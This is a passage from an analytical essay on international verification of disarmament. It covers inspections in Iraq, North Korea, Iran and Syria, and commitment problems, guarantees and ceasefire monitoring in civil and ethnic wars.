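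Coe and Vaynman's claim that the war would have been avoided is harder to accept. Iraq opened presidential sites to UNMOVIC in 2002 and 2003, and the United States invaded anyway. They reply, in effect, that a permanent and much larger inspection force could have satisfied Washington. They cite the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that later looked for the weapons, as proof that such thorough searching was possible. But that team worked after Saddam had fallen. Blix told the Council that fear of Saddam's government had cast doubt on every interview, and more inspectors would not have removed that fear.

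### What the Iraq Survey Group found

Charles Duelfer, a former deputy chairman of UNSCOM, led the Iraq Survey Group when it published its main report in 2004. The group concluded that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction and had suspended its programmes by 1996, but planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It agreed with the UN that only two Scuds were missing. Neither the UN inspectors nor the survey group found stockpiles of chemical weapons.

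American forces later found almost 5,000 chemical munitions from the 1980s. UNMOVIC had warned that some might remain, because Iraqi units had stored chemical and ordinary shells together and sometimes marked them alike. The finds show that the inspectors' count was incomplete, but they are not evidence of a programme that was still running.

The inspectors were also wrong to suspect that Iraq still had anthrax. Iraqi scientists told the survey group that in 1991 they had disposed of some of it near one of Saddam's palaces. They had kept this from the UN because they feared Saddam's reaction. In its 2006 summary, UNMOVIC wrote that Iraq appeared to have destroyed all its bulk biological agents in 1991.

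The inspectors' main finding, that they had seen no evidence of active programmes, was nevertheless correct. American intelligence agencies had concluded in 1997, 1999 and 2002 that Iraq was still pursuing forbidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman cite an official American inquiry which found that this judgement rested almost entirely on presumption. Iraq had hidden things so well in the past that analysts did not expect to find direct evidence.

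This belief was so hard to change because UNMOVIC's work could sway only officials who already thought UNMOVIC was good at finding hidden weapons. Suppose, as an invented example, that an official is 90 per cent sure Iraq has hidden weapons and thinks inspectors would have a 20 per cent chance of finding them. If the inspectors find nothing, the official should still be about 88 per cent sure. If the official had instead given the inspectors a 90 per cent chance, he or she should end up only about 47 per cent sure.

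An article in The Foreign Service Journal (2010) suggests that Saddam knew he had disarmed and wrongly assumed that the United States must know it too.

The Bush administration also wanted regime change in Iraq, which a clean report from inspectors could not deliver. MERIP's *A Case for Concern, Not a Case for War* (2003), published two months before the invasion, pointed out that both President Bush and Congress strongly backed regime change, while no other member of the Security Council had it as official policy. The US demand for it also gave Iraq less reason to cooperate, since Saddam could not count on staying in power even if he satisfied the inspectors.

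UNMOVIC's reforms had mostly answered complaints that UNSCOM was too close to the United States, but they gave Washington little new reason to believe a report that Iraq had no banned weapons. The United Nations reported that by the end of May 2003, the American-led units searching Iraq for weapons had not asked UNMOVIC for information or help, although UNMOVIC held the archives of every UN inspection since 1991.

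## What happens when inspectors report a breach or are shut out

UNMOVIC reported directly to the Security Council. IAEA and OPCW inspectors work for organisations with their own governing bodies, so their findings pass through several groups, each of which can delay them, before reaching anyone who can order sanctions.

| Step | IAEA | OPCW |
|---|---|---|
| Staff report a problem | To the Board of Governors | To the Executive Council |
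| Governments judge it | The Board, by a majority of those voting | The Council, by two-thirds of its members, or a conference of all members, by two-thirds of those voting |
| The organisation applies its own penalties | It can cut off technical help and suspend membership rights | It can suspend membership rights and recommend joint measures |
| The case goes to the UN | The Board must report non-compliance | The Council or the conference may refer grave cases |
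| The Security Council orders sanctions | Nine of 15 votes, and no veto from the five permanent members | The same |

Much depends on whether inspectors report a breach or only that they cannot verify compliance. They may lack the evidence to judge compliance because the state has shut them out, or because of a war or a lost record. A finding of breach means they have evidence that the state failed in a particular duty. That duty may be to declare material or give inspectors access, so even a proven breach does not by itself show that the state is building a weapon.

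### North Korea, 1992–94

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not bring a safeguards agreement into force until April 1992. The next month it declared about 90 grams of plutonium, roughly a hundredth of a significant quantity. It said it had separated the plutonium in 1990, in a single operation on damaged fuel rods from its reactor at Yongbyon.

Inspectors tested this account by dating the plutonium. Plutonium from a reactor includes some plutonium-241, half of which turns into americium in about 14 years. Chemical separation removes the americium, which then builds up again, reaching about 5 per cent of the amount of plutonium-241 after one year and about 16 per cent after three. Particles that the inspectors wiped from equipment at Yongbyon had different ages, which pointed to separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The plutonium also did not match the waste supposedly from the same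 operation. North Korea had evidently separated plutonium more often than it admitted, but inspectors could not tell from the samples whether the missing amount was grams or kilograms.

The inspectors hoped to find the answer in nuclear waste at two undeclared sites nearby. American satellite pictures showed that North Korea had tried to disguise the sites. In February 1993 Hans Blix, who then ran the IAEA, asked for a special inspection, and North Korea refused, saying they were military sites. Blix took the unusual step of showing the American pictures to the Board in a closed session. North Korea said the agency was acting for its enemy.

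The Board gave North Korea a month to comply. Instead, on 12 March, North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April, only five weeks after its demand, the Board found North Korea in non-compliance, added that the agency could not verify that no material had gone to weapons, and reported the case to the Security Council.

The Security Council did much less. China opposed sanctions, and in May the Council called on North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal. After talks with the United States, North Korea suspended the withdrawal the day before it would have taken effect, but still kept the inspectors out of the waste sites.

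In May 1994 North Korea began removing about 8,000 fuel rods from its Yongbyon reactor without letting inspectors set aside the ones they wanted to measure. Measurements could have shown whether the reactor still held its first load of fuel or whether North Korea had already removed some and extracted the plutonium. Workers destroyed that evidence by mixing up the rods. The IAEA's Board cut off technical help, and North Korea left the agency. The United States pressed for sanctions and considered bombing Yongbyon, although a war would have exposed Seoul to North Korean artillery fire.

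Former President Jimmy Carter then flew to Pyongyang, and in October the two governments signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea froze its reactor and its plutonium plant under IAEA monitoring and stopped building two larger reactors. In return it was to receive 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year and two modern power reactors. It did not have to settle the plutonium question until construction of those reactors was well advanced, and they were never finished. The deal collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the NPT and, in 2006, tested a bomb.

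### Iran's access before the June 2025 finding

The 2015 deal gave the IAEA more access in Iran than the NPT alone required. Inspectors could follow uranium from the mine onwards and visit the workshops that made centrifuge parts. If Iran refused them entry to an undeclared place, a commission of the deal's eight participants could order access with five votes, so Iran, Russia and China together could not block it. But the procedure could take 24 days, which might have been long enough for Iran to move equipment or clean a small laboratory.

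President Trump took the United States out of the Iran nuclear deal in 2018. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and closed its centrifuge workshops to inspectors. IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) records that Iran also stopped giving early notice of new nuclear plants, and that the agency no longer knows how many centrifuges the country has. Inspectors had therefore lost the ability to monitor part of Iran's nuclear program four years before its nuclear sites were bombed.

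Iran removed 27 of the agency's cameras in June 2022, after the Board criticised it. In September 2023 it withdrew its approval of about a third of the agency's most experienced inspectors for Iran, including enrichment specialists, and accused Western governments of misusing the Board. The Board could object but could not overrule the decision. In both cases Iran responded to political pressure by restricting the inspectors, who had not applied it.

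On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. The finding concerned uranium traces at undeclared sites, which the agency had spent years asking Iran to explain, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The Board said separately that the agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material, but it did not say that Iran was making a bomb.

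### The strikes and the missing uranium

Israel attacked Iran the next day, striking nuclear sites, commanders and scientists over 12 days. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began and by the end of the month had decided to withdraw all its inspectors. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

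The IAEA estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg. The stock contains up to 265 kg of uranium-235, or about ten and a half significant quantities, which is the source of the often-quoted figure of ten bombs. The uranium would need further enrichment to reach the usual weapons grade of about 90 per cent. The IAEA believes that more than 200 kg is still at one site, but it has not been able to check.

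In September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on how inspections could resume. According to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*, Iran let inspectors into every undamaged facility at least once between June 2025 and February 2026. But it did not let them into the bombed sites or submit the special report that its safeguards agreement requires on the material there.

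In November 2025 the Board asked Grossi to report on Iran's uranium, including its quantities and locations. Iran ended the Cairo agreement the same day. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* quotes Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, complaining that the resolution had disrupted cooperation. But the IAEA had already reported that Iran had taken no steps to carry out the agreement.

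In early 2026 commercial satellite pictures showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. The pictures could not show whether the vehicles were moving any of it. On 2 February Iran had told the agency that normal safeguards were "legally untenable and materially impracticable". When the agency asked four days later to visit the tunnels, Iran repeated that position.

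The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February, killing Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, and inspections stopped again. Inspectors have since returned only to the Bushehr nuclear power plant, which they visited in June and on 12–15 September. Bushehr runs on Russian uranium enriched to 4.5 per cent, so inspectors learn nothing there about the missing stock. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) adds that the agency does not know the exact location of one declared enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors had been due to visit it on the day the first strikes began.

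By November 2026 the IAEA had gone 17 months without verifying uranium that it should normally check every month. In its report of 13 November, quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, the agency said it could not conclude that no material had been diverted. It lacks the evidence to rule out diversion, but it has not found that anyone took the uranium for a weapon. In October Grossi told the Security Council that he had seen no attempt since June 2025 to repair or rebuild the damaged plants, La Nouvelle Tribune (2026) reports. That is mildly reassuring about the plants, but satellite images cannot verify uranium that fits in a few dozen steel cylinders.

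### Iran's charge against the inspectors

Iran argues that inspections help the countries that bomb it. Mehr News Agency's *Iran rules out IAEA inspection amid continued US threats* reports that Reza Najafi, Iran's ambassador in Vienna, told the Board in November 2026 that Iran would not accept "being bombed on the one hand" while being pressed for details of its sites and material on the other. The United States has offered up to $20 million for information on the nuclear programme. Kazem Gharibabadi, one of Iran's deputy foreign ministers, suggested that the request to inspect the damaged sites was probably meant to find out how well American weapons had worked.

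Iranian officials have named several conditions for inspections. Gharibabadi said Iran would allow no access to the damaged facilities until its demands were met and the war was over for good. President Masoud Pezeshkian offered verification as part of a diplomatic agreement. Najafi said Iran would meanwhile judge each inspection request separately and reconsider which of the agency's inspectors to admit, according to Al-Ahed News' *Iran Rejects Unrestricted Nuclear Inspections Amid Attack Threats*.

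The IAEA and Western governments reply that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement, even during a war. In the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), Britain, France, Germany and the United States acknowledge that safety concerns have affected inspections, but say that no technical or nuclear safety reason now keeps inspectors from the damaged plants. An American diplomat added that inspectors had worked in Ukraine throughout the war there, and called Ukraine a worse and more constant war zone.

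The Ukrainian comparison is a good reply to the claim that inspections are too dangerous for the inspectors, but not to the fear that they are dangerous for the host. Nobody is asking Ukraine to tell Russia where it keeps uranium that Russia has threatened to bomb. The Board that asked Iran for the locations includes the United States, and President Trump said in October that he was deciding whether to make a deal with Iran or "finish them off". This is very close to Coe and Vaynman's trade-off. A third party is supposed to ease that trade-off by keeping the details to itself, but Iran loses much of that protection when the Board asks for the locations.

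Other parts of Iran's case are weaker. Iran has not shown that the attackers used information from inspectors, and the main plants at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan were widely known. Fear of revealing targets also does not explain why Iran has kept inspectors away from undamaged research sites in Tehran that they visited in 2025, unless it thinks any visit is unsafe while the war continues. And a government that had diverted uranium would give the same reasons for keeping inspectors out.

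Iran also says that the Board's vote of June 2025 gave Israel a pretext for the attack that soon followed. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu has said that he ordered preparations for the attack in November 2024, seven months before the vote. The vote may have made the attack easier to justify without having caused it.

Najafi accuses the whole agency of "deadly silence" about the strikes, and contrasts this with the resolutions that condemned Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi reactor. The accusation is unfair to Grossi, who told the Board on the first day of the attacks that nobody should ever attack a nuclear facility and repeated this in a June 2026 statement (IAEA, 2026). It is fairer to the Board, which passed a resolution that month by 21 votes to 3, with 10 abstentions. The resolution regrets Iran's year-long failure to give access and does not mention the strikes.

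### From Vienna to the Security Council

The IAEA's statute requires the Board to report non-compliance to the Security Council. The Board reported North Korea at once but waited almost 15 months to report Iran. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) describes repeated postponements, each meant to give Iran time to change course. The Board voted to report Iran on 9 September 2026 by 23 votes to 3, with Russia, China and Niger against and 8 abstentions.

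The delay left room for diplomacy, and an earlier report would probably have met the same opposition in the Security Council. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) contrasts this referral with the one in 2006, after which the Council ordered Iran to stop some of its nuclear work and imposed several rounds of sanctions when it refused. Russia and China called the 2026 referral political and without legal basis. The Council voted 11 to 2 to put Iran on the agenda and heard from Grossi on 27 October, but Russia and China can veto any new penalty. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a research organisation that works to prevent wars, called the referral "an exercise in futility" in AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

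The negotiators of the 2015 Iran deal had expected this difficulty and included a "snapback" procedure to keep a veto from blocking the return of sanctions. Any participant could report serious non-performance, and the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A veto could therefore only block continued relief. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned on 27 September, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over 'Snapback' Sanctions*.

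Russia and China say the snapback procedure was invalid. They argue that the countries that triggered it had broken the deal, and that the United States started the crisis by leaving it. A year later, the committee that should oversee the sanctions had never met, as Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* reports. It had no chair or panel of experts. Snapback produced a legal decision without Russia's consent, but it could not make Russia or China carry it out.

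Some Iranians are also thinking about North Korea's example. The Insider, a Russian news outlet, reports that on 12 November 2026 the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses Iran's Supreme Leader, urged the government to consider leaving the NPT. A state may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. Leaving would not excuse earlier breaches, but Iran would no longer have to accept the inspections the treaty requires.

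### Naming the attacker in Syria

OPCW inspectors in Syria could establish a breach but were not allowed to say who was responsible. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened to bomb the country. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped remove and destroy. The Security Council warned that it would impose measures if Syria did not comply.

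Reports of chlorine attacks continued, and in 2014 the OPCW set up a Fact-Finding Mission to establish whether chemical weapons had been used. The mission could report that victims had breathed chlorine but could not say who was responsible, so governments could still blame the side they already opposed.

In 2015 the Security Council, with Russia's vote, created a joint UN and OPCW team to identify those responsible. Over two years the team blamed Syrian government forces for three chlorine attacks and for the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, and the Islamic State group for two attacks with mustard agent. Russia rejected the findings against the Syrian government, complaining that investigators had not visited Khan Shaykhun and had relied on samples and witnesses from opposition-held areas. The complaint about the visit had some merit, but the Syrian government had itself handed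 over samples from the town that contained sarin, and the team's chemists found that the sarin matched Syria's old stockpile.

Russia and China had already vetoed sanctions over the chlorine attacks in February 2017. That autumn Russia also vetoed proposals to extend the team's mandate, and the team stopped work. In June 2018 the OPCW's members gave the job to the OPCW itself, where Russia had a vote but no veto.

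The OPCW's new Investigation and Identification Team reported in April 2020 that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine at Ltamenah in March 2017. The Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons involved, but Syria did not. In April 2021 the OPCW's members voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's right to vote and hold office in the organization, the first time they had punished a member in this way.

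The most damaging dispute was about Douma, where an attack in April 2018 killed 43 people. The Fact-Finding Mission found reasonable grounds to believe that chlorine had been used there. Then a leaked engineering assessment by an OPCW employee suggested that the two gas cylinders had been placed by hand rather than dropped from the air. Russia presented the leak as proof that managers had suppressed inconvenient evidence. An inquiry commissioned by the OPCW found that two former inspectors had breached confidentiality and did not know all the later evidence. In 2023 the identification team concluded that a Syrian helicopter had dropped the cylinders.

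The organisation would have been in a stronger position if it had published the competing analysis and its reasons for rejecting it. The rules that protect witnesses and states also made an ordinary disagreement among experts look like a cover-up.

Giving OPCW staff the task of naming who had used chemical weapons ended the organisation's habit of agreeing by consensus. Russia opposed the budget that paid for the new team, and Dutch authorities caught Russian intelligence officers trying to break into the OPCW's computer network in April 2018. Twenty-four countries had opposed giving the staff this task, but only 15 opposed punishing Syria on the basis of their findings. This is only modest evidence that most members did not lose confidence, because the two questions were different and many countries abstained.

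The OPCW also kept its attribution findings separate from the many things it could not verify. For a decade its staff reported that they could not consider Syria's original declaration accurate and complete, because samples and documents did not match what Syria had told them. These discrepancies did not prove that Syria had a hidden arsenal, and the staff could properly investigate many of them only after Bashar al-Assad lost power in December 2024 and the new government let them in.

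### Is inspection worthless without enforcement?

Iklé's argument about deterrence seems to imply that detecting a breach does not ensure that the violator is punished or stops. The United States offered North Korea fuel and reactors after inspectors caught it, and Syria went on using chemical weapons after the joint team had named it as responsible for attacks.

But inspection does more than deter. Grossi told the Security Council that the IAEA had drawn safeguards conclusions for 179 states in 2025, according to Anews' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026). Most of those states were not about to build a bomb, and an outside check is useful to them even if the Security Council can't agree on how to respond to a state that cheats.

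A finding can also matter when formal enforcement is blocked. The plutonium discrepancy led the United States to negotiate with North Korea, and the resulting freeze kept the Yongbyon reactor shut for eight years. The threat of war and the offer of reactors contributed much to that outcome, but without the inspectors Washington would have had only its own suspicions to bargain over. In Syria's case, the OPCW's members used the one serious penalty they could impose without Russia's consent.

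Enforcement can make verification worse. The bombing of Iran wrecked its known enrichment plants but also ended the inspections that had kept track of its uranium. Before the strikes, the IAEA could account for almost all of the uranium enriched to 60 per cent. Now neither the agency nor its Board knows how much has survived. Any settlement will have to start with the 440.9 kg that inspectors estimated in June 2025, and someone Iran is willing to let in will have to find out where it went.

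## Why verification is harder in ethnic conflict

In Iran, the IAEA at least knows roughly how much uranium it is looking for. Inspectors checking whether a rebel group has disarmed rarely have such a figure. The group may have stolen rifles from police stations and smuggled in others without keeping records, and its members can bury them in fields or hide them at home. If the group hands over 500 old rifles and says it has no more, inspectors have no reliable total to check that against.

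Before Yugoslavia broke up in 1991, its army had trained most men for war and distributed infantry weapons across the country. Posen (1993), in *The Security Dilemma and Ethnic Conflict*, points out that conscription makes arms theft easier, because thieves with military training know what to look for and how to move it. He also describes small bands of fanatics who attack civilians and are hard to control. Political leaders can deny responsibility for these bands, so a monitor may confirm an attack without learning whether a party to the agreement ordered it.

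Even a single incident can be hard to judge, as happened in Colombia's war with the FARC rebels, though that war was not mainly ethnic. *Ceasefires as bargaining instruments in intrastate conflicts* (Sticher, 2021) cites a conflict database that records only five battle deaths between the two sides from July 2015 to November 2016. The last two killed were FARC fighters. The group's chief negotiator said they were on their way to a demobilisation zone, while the army said they were 69 kilometres from one and involved in crime.

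The parties are also unequal. One is usually the recognised government, which can refuse monitors entry and will still have an army after the rebels have disbanded. *Does Peacekeeping Keep Peace* (Fortna 2004) found that states with large armies were much less likely to receive peacekeepers. Nigeria, Mexico, India and the Philippines resisted peacekeeping in their own civil wars while taking part in missions elsewhere.

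One side may see foreign monitors as relatives or protectors of the other. Serbian propaganda in the early 1990s stressed Croatia's links with Germany, which had set up a murderous Croatian regime during the Second World War. German monitors would have had little hope of convincing Serbs that Croatia was keeping an agreement.

### The ethnic security dilemma

A security dilemma arises when the steps one party takes to protect itself frighten another into doing the same, leaving both less safe. Scholars had mostly applied the idea to states, which have no government above them. Posen applied it to ethnic groups in a collapsing state, where they can no longer rely on the police or army for protection.

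Groups in ethnic conflicts mostly fight with infantry and simple weapons, so their strength depends heavily on how many people will fight and how committed they are. Group solidarity is therefore a military asset. When politicians and newspapers retell old massacres to strengthen it, the neighbouring group interprets this as preparation for an attack and starts doing the same. Inspectors could count every rifle in a district and still be unable to tell either side whether the other's solidarity was meant for defence or attack.

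Settlement patterns can make attacking first seem safer. Many Serbs in Croatia lived in pockets surrounded by Croats, and Posen argues that Serbia could have rescued them only with a fast offensive. Small armed bands can also terrorise unarmed villagers into leaving, and defending every village against them is very hard.

Timing added to the pressure. By October 1990 the Yugoslav army had begun to impound the heavy weapons held for Croatia's territorial defence, which gave the Serbs a large but temporary advantage. Croatia was slightly richer than Serbia and seemed better at finding allies, so its forces were likely to grow. Croatia had also reclassified its Serbs as a minority, asked them to take a loyalty oath and begun replacing Serbian police officers with Croats. Posen thinks that delaying secession would have been militarily wiser for the Croats, but that they probably expected the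 Serbs to strike soon.

Such wars can have causes other than fear. Leaders may want territory, or may stir up fear to stay in power. In Somalia, Siad Barre's government did much to cause the state's collapse. Some writers prefer the term "insecurity dilemma" for weak states, where the government threatens its own people and fears them in return. *The Intra-State Security Dilemma* (Roe 1999) reviews both ideas. The cause matters for inspection, because better information may calm a frightened group but will not change the mind of a leader who wants a war.

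### Why perfect inspection may not be enough

Even if inspectors could find every weapon, the weaker side might still refuse to disarm. The political scientist James Fearon explained why in the 1990s, using the Serbs in Croatia as an example. The majority in a new state may sincerely promise to treat a minority well, but once its army and police are strong enough, it can break the promise and the minority will be unable to stop it. The minority can foresee this, so it may prefer to fight while it still has a chance. This is a commitment problem, in which a party cannot bind itself to keep a promise that it will later have reason to break.

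In a hypothetical two-stage example, a government and a minority are fighting over something worth 100, and continuing the war would destroy 20 of it.

| Outcome | Minority gets | Government gets |
|---|---|---|
| The war continues | 30 | 50 |
| The minority disarms and the government keeps the deal | 40 | 60 |
| The minority disarms and the government breaks the deal | 10 | 90 |

In the first stage, the minority decides whether to disarm. The inspectors see everything, so the minority cannot hide any weapons. In the second stage, the government decides whether to honor the deal, and it gains 30 by breaking it. The minority expects this. It would be left with 10 if it disarmed and can get 30 by fighting on, so it keeps its weapons. Each side ends up 10 worse off than under the deal.

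Better inspectors would not help, because even an accurate report of the government's breach would come too late for the minority to respond. In Coe and Vaynman's model, by contrast, a state that discovers cheating can still respond.

Suppose disarming is worth 40 to the minority if the government keeps the deal and 10 if it doesn't, while staying armed is worth 30. Let g be the chance, in the minority's view, that the government will keep the deal. The minority will disarm only if 40g + 10(1 − g) is at least 30, so g must be at least two-thirds. If a broken deal would mean a massacre, worth −200 to the minority instead of 10, g must be at least about 96 per cent. *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (Walter 1997) makes the same point, that a disarmament plan that is 95 per cent free of risk may look acceptable on paper but not to the people who have to disarm.

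An outside guarantor can raise g by threatening to punish the government for breaking the deal. In the example, the penalty has to be larger than 30. If the government thinks there is only an even chance that the guarantor will act, the penalty has to be larger than 60.

Walter argues that this problem explains why civil wars so rarely end in agreements. Between 1940 and 1990, 55 per cent of wars between states ended through negotiation, but only 20 per cent of civil wars did. States that make peace can withdraw behind their borders and keep their armies, while the sides in a civil war have to merge their armies into one. They can do it slowly and in matching steps, but at some point the weaker side will no longer be able to defend itself. New courts and police forces offer little reassurance, because they are untested and run by former enemies.

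Provisions that make an agreement easier to adjust may not help either. *Does flexibility promote the implementation of civil war ceasefire agreements* finds that ceasefires with more such provisions are more likely to be violated. Its explanation is that flexible terms suit parties who will keep dealing with each other. A group that has disarmed may not get another chance to negotiate.

The guarantor's promise also has to be credible. Walter thinks the guarantor must have its own interest in the country, have enough force to punish either side, and give a visible sign that it will act. Britain met these conditions in Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe. In 1977 the rebel leader Robert Mugabe said he would rather have the rebels control the army and the white leader, Ian Smith, hold every seat in parliament than win a majority and let Smith keep the army. The rebels signed a settlement in 1979, after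 Britain agreed to send 1,200 Commonwealth troops, including some to the places where rebel fighters would assemble. Mugabe later called their presence there "really vital". Britain was not neutral, and Walter thinks its perceived sympathy for the white settlers made them feel safer too.

### How strong is the evidence for guarantees?

Walter tested the argument on 41 civil wars that ended between 1940 and 1990. Walter counted a settlement as successful if the two sides had really bargained over it and it ended the war for at least five years. A guarantee could be anything from a leader's public promise to a force of more than 10,000 soldiers.

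| | Wars | Successful settlements |
|---|---|---|
| Serious talks, with an outside guarantee | 6 | 6 |
| Serious talks, without a guarantee | 11 | 2 |
| No serious talks | 24 | 0 |

The two settlements without a guarantee were in Colombia in 1958 and Yemen in 1970. Walter argues that both support the theory, because neither country had organised partisan armies to disband. Having a mediator made little difference, as half of the successful settlements had none.

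The result is striking, but it rests on only six guarantees, and Walter's way of counting them favours the theory. She counted very large foreign forces as a guarantee if they had brought peace. She counted agreements in Chad in 1979 and Uganda in 1985 as having no guarantee because the peacekeepers they provided for did not arrive as planned. That is reasonable for testing whether guarantees work once carried out, but a group deciding whether to disarm has to judge beforehand whether the promise will be kept.

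Some of the successes were also fragile. Walter counts Lebanon's 1976 agreement, backed by Syrian troops, as a success, although historians usually date the Lebanese civil war from 1975 to 1990. In Sudan, Emperor Haile Selassie of neighbouring Ethiopia personally guaranteed the southern rebels' safety in 1972, but he lost his throne two years later. The peace lasted until 1983, when Sudan's president abolished the south's self-government. The agreement therefore passed the five-year test but later failed as Fearon's argument would predict.

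Besides the emperor's word, the Sudanese agreement gave southerners their own regional government and half the posts in the army's southern command. Walter found that agreements with weaker guarantees tended to have more detailed power-sharing arrangements, which suggests that a group can partly protect itself by keeping some soldiers and some say in government.

*Liberal Social Reconstruction and the Resolution of Civil Wars in Central America* questions whether a settlement needs a forceful guarantee. The wars in El Salvador and Guatemala ended in the 1990s, too late to be included in Walter's data, and neither has resumed. Both countries had UN missions, but no foreign army that could have protected the rebels from the government.

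In 1997 Walter wrote that unarmed observers without military backing would do little good. Walter's later book, *Committing to Peace*, which covers civil wars up to 1992, allows for a larger role for inspectors. It describes "third-party enforcement or verification" as critical while the parties carry out a treaty, and adds that the parties also need guarantees of a share in power.

### Peacekeepers and unarmed observers

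*Why Peace endures* (Caplan 2017) reports that 59 of the 105 countries that had a civil war between 1945 and 2013 later relapsed into violent conflict. Fortna studied whether peacekeepers reduce this risk, using 115 periods of peace during or after civil wars since 1944. In a simple comparison, peacekeepers seem to make little difference, as war resumed in 42 per cent of the cases without them and 39 per cent of the cases with them.

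That comparison would be misleading if peacekeepers went mainly to the places where peace was most likely to fail, so Fortna first examined where they went. They seldom went to countries where one side had won outright, which is where peace tends to last longest. After the Cold War, missions that relied on the parties' consent were also less likely where the two sides had signed a formal peace treaty. Among post-Cold War cases with no clear winner, war resumed in 8 of 16 without UN peacekeepers and 8 of 23 with them.

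Fortna then estimated the risk that war would resume at any given time, adjusting for ten features of each case, including who won, how many people died and how developed the country was. After 1989, the risk was 68 per cent lower while peacekeepers were present, and 84 per cent lower when the estimate also counted peace that held after they left. The following are the estimates for different types of mission while they were in the country.

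| Type of mission after the Cold War | Cases | Reduction in the risk of war |
|---|---|---|
| Unarmed observers | 7 | 81% |
| Lightly armed peacekeepers | 8 | 86% |
| Peacekeepers with a large civilian staff | 7 | 53% |
| Forces with a mandate to impose peace | 12 | 43% |

Unarmed observers do much better here than Walter would expect. The estimate for observers after the Cold War is imprecise because it rests on only seven cases, but data since 1947 give a similar, statistically firmer result. But Fortna could adjust only for factors the data recorded. Observers need the parties' consent, and parties that consent may already be more willing to keep the peace, which would make observers look more effective than they are. Hultman, Kathman and Shannon (2016), in *United Nations peacekeeping dynamics and duration post civil conflict peace*, argue that the number and type of personnel matter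 as well as whether a mission is present.

Walter and Fortna may both be right, because they studied different decisions. Walter asked whether enemies would agree to merge their armies and then carry out the agreement. Fortna's cases begin after the fighting has stopped, and in some of them, such as Cyprus, both sides kept their forces. An observer can help two armed groups avoid a war that starts by accident or rumour, even if the observer could not persuade either group to disarm.

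### What monitoring adds to a ceasefire

In *The Logic of Ceasefires in Civil War*, Clayton and Sticher studied written ceasefires in civil wars from 1990 to 2019. They identified three classes: simple promises to stop fighting, preliminary ceasefires that add a way to check compliance, and definitive ceasefires that also deal with demobilisation and the political dispute. Their main measure was how long each ceasefire lasted before battle deaths passed a set number or a new ceasefire replaced it.

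Sticher's dissertation gives estimates for 190 ceasefires, of which 147 ended during the study. At any given time, a preliminary ceasefire was about 52 per cent less likely to end than a simple promise, and a definitive one about 71 per cent less likely. But roughly half of the ceasefires that ended did so because another ceasefire replaced them, which may be a sign of progress. If only renewed violence counts as an ending, the reductions are about 50 and 57 per cent, and the difference between preliminary and definitive ceasefires is no longer statistically clear.

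These figures fit the view that checking compliance helps, but parties close to a settlement may also be more willing to accept monitors. In another of Sticher's estimates, monitoring was associated with about a 56 per cent lower risk of a ceasefire ending if the ceasefire was not definitive, but about an 80 per cent higher risk if it was. Sticher suggests that negotiators may write monitoring into a definitive ceasefire when they expect trouble.

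Sudan is a more favourable example. The government and the southern rebels agreed to a ceasefire in 2002, but new fighting threatened their peace talks in early 2003. The two sides then added a verification and monitoring team, among other measures. Sticher recounts that the ceasefire stayed in place until they reached a peace agreement in 2005.

Monitoring can also encourage breaches. Verjee argues in *The processes, practices, and consequences of international ceasefire monitoring* that monitoring produces both compliance and noncompliance. A party may break a ceasefire to find out what the monitors can detect, or whether anyone abroad will object. In a brief on Ukraine, the Global Public Policy Institute in Berlin (GPPi, 2025) warns that monitoring is no substitute for security guarantees and may freeze a conflict while giving an illusion of progress. Governments like monitoring partly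 because sending unarmed monitors is cheap and carries little political risk.

### Do ethnic wars differ from other civil wars?

The commitment problem does not depend on ethnicity. In Walter's data, 3 of the 12 ethnic wars ended in a successful settlement, compared with 5 of the other 29. Fortna estimated that, after the Cold War, the risk of renewed war was more than twice as high where the sides had different ethnic or religious identities, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no difference. Of four earlier studies Fortna cites, two found that such wars were more likely to resume and two found no significant difference.

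Fearon and Laitin found that ethnic diversity does not by itself make a country more prone to civil war. In an earlier article, *Explaining Interethnic Cooperation* (1996), they point out that peaceful relations between ethnic groups are far more common than large-scale violence.

The evidence therefore supports the narrower claim that verification is harder in civil wars than between states, and that ethnicity can make some of the difficulties worse. In 1958 Colombia's two main parties ended their war by agreeing to alternate the presidency and split political posts equally. Voters can change parties more easily than ethnic groups, so an ethnic minority may expect to lose every election. Its members are also more likely to have relatives across a border, and the government will fear that those relatives will help them.

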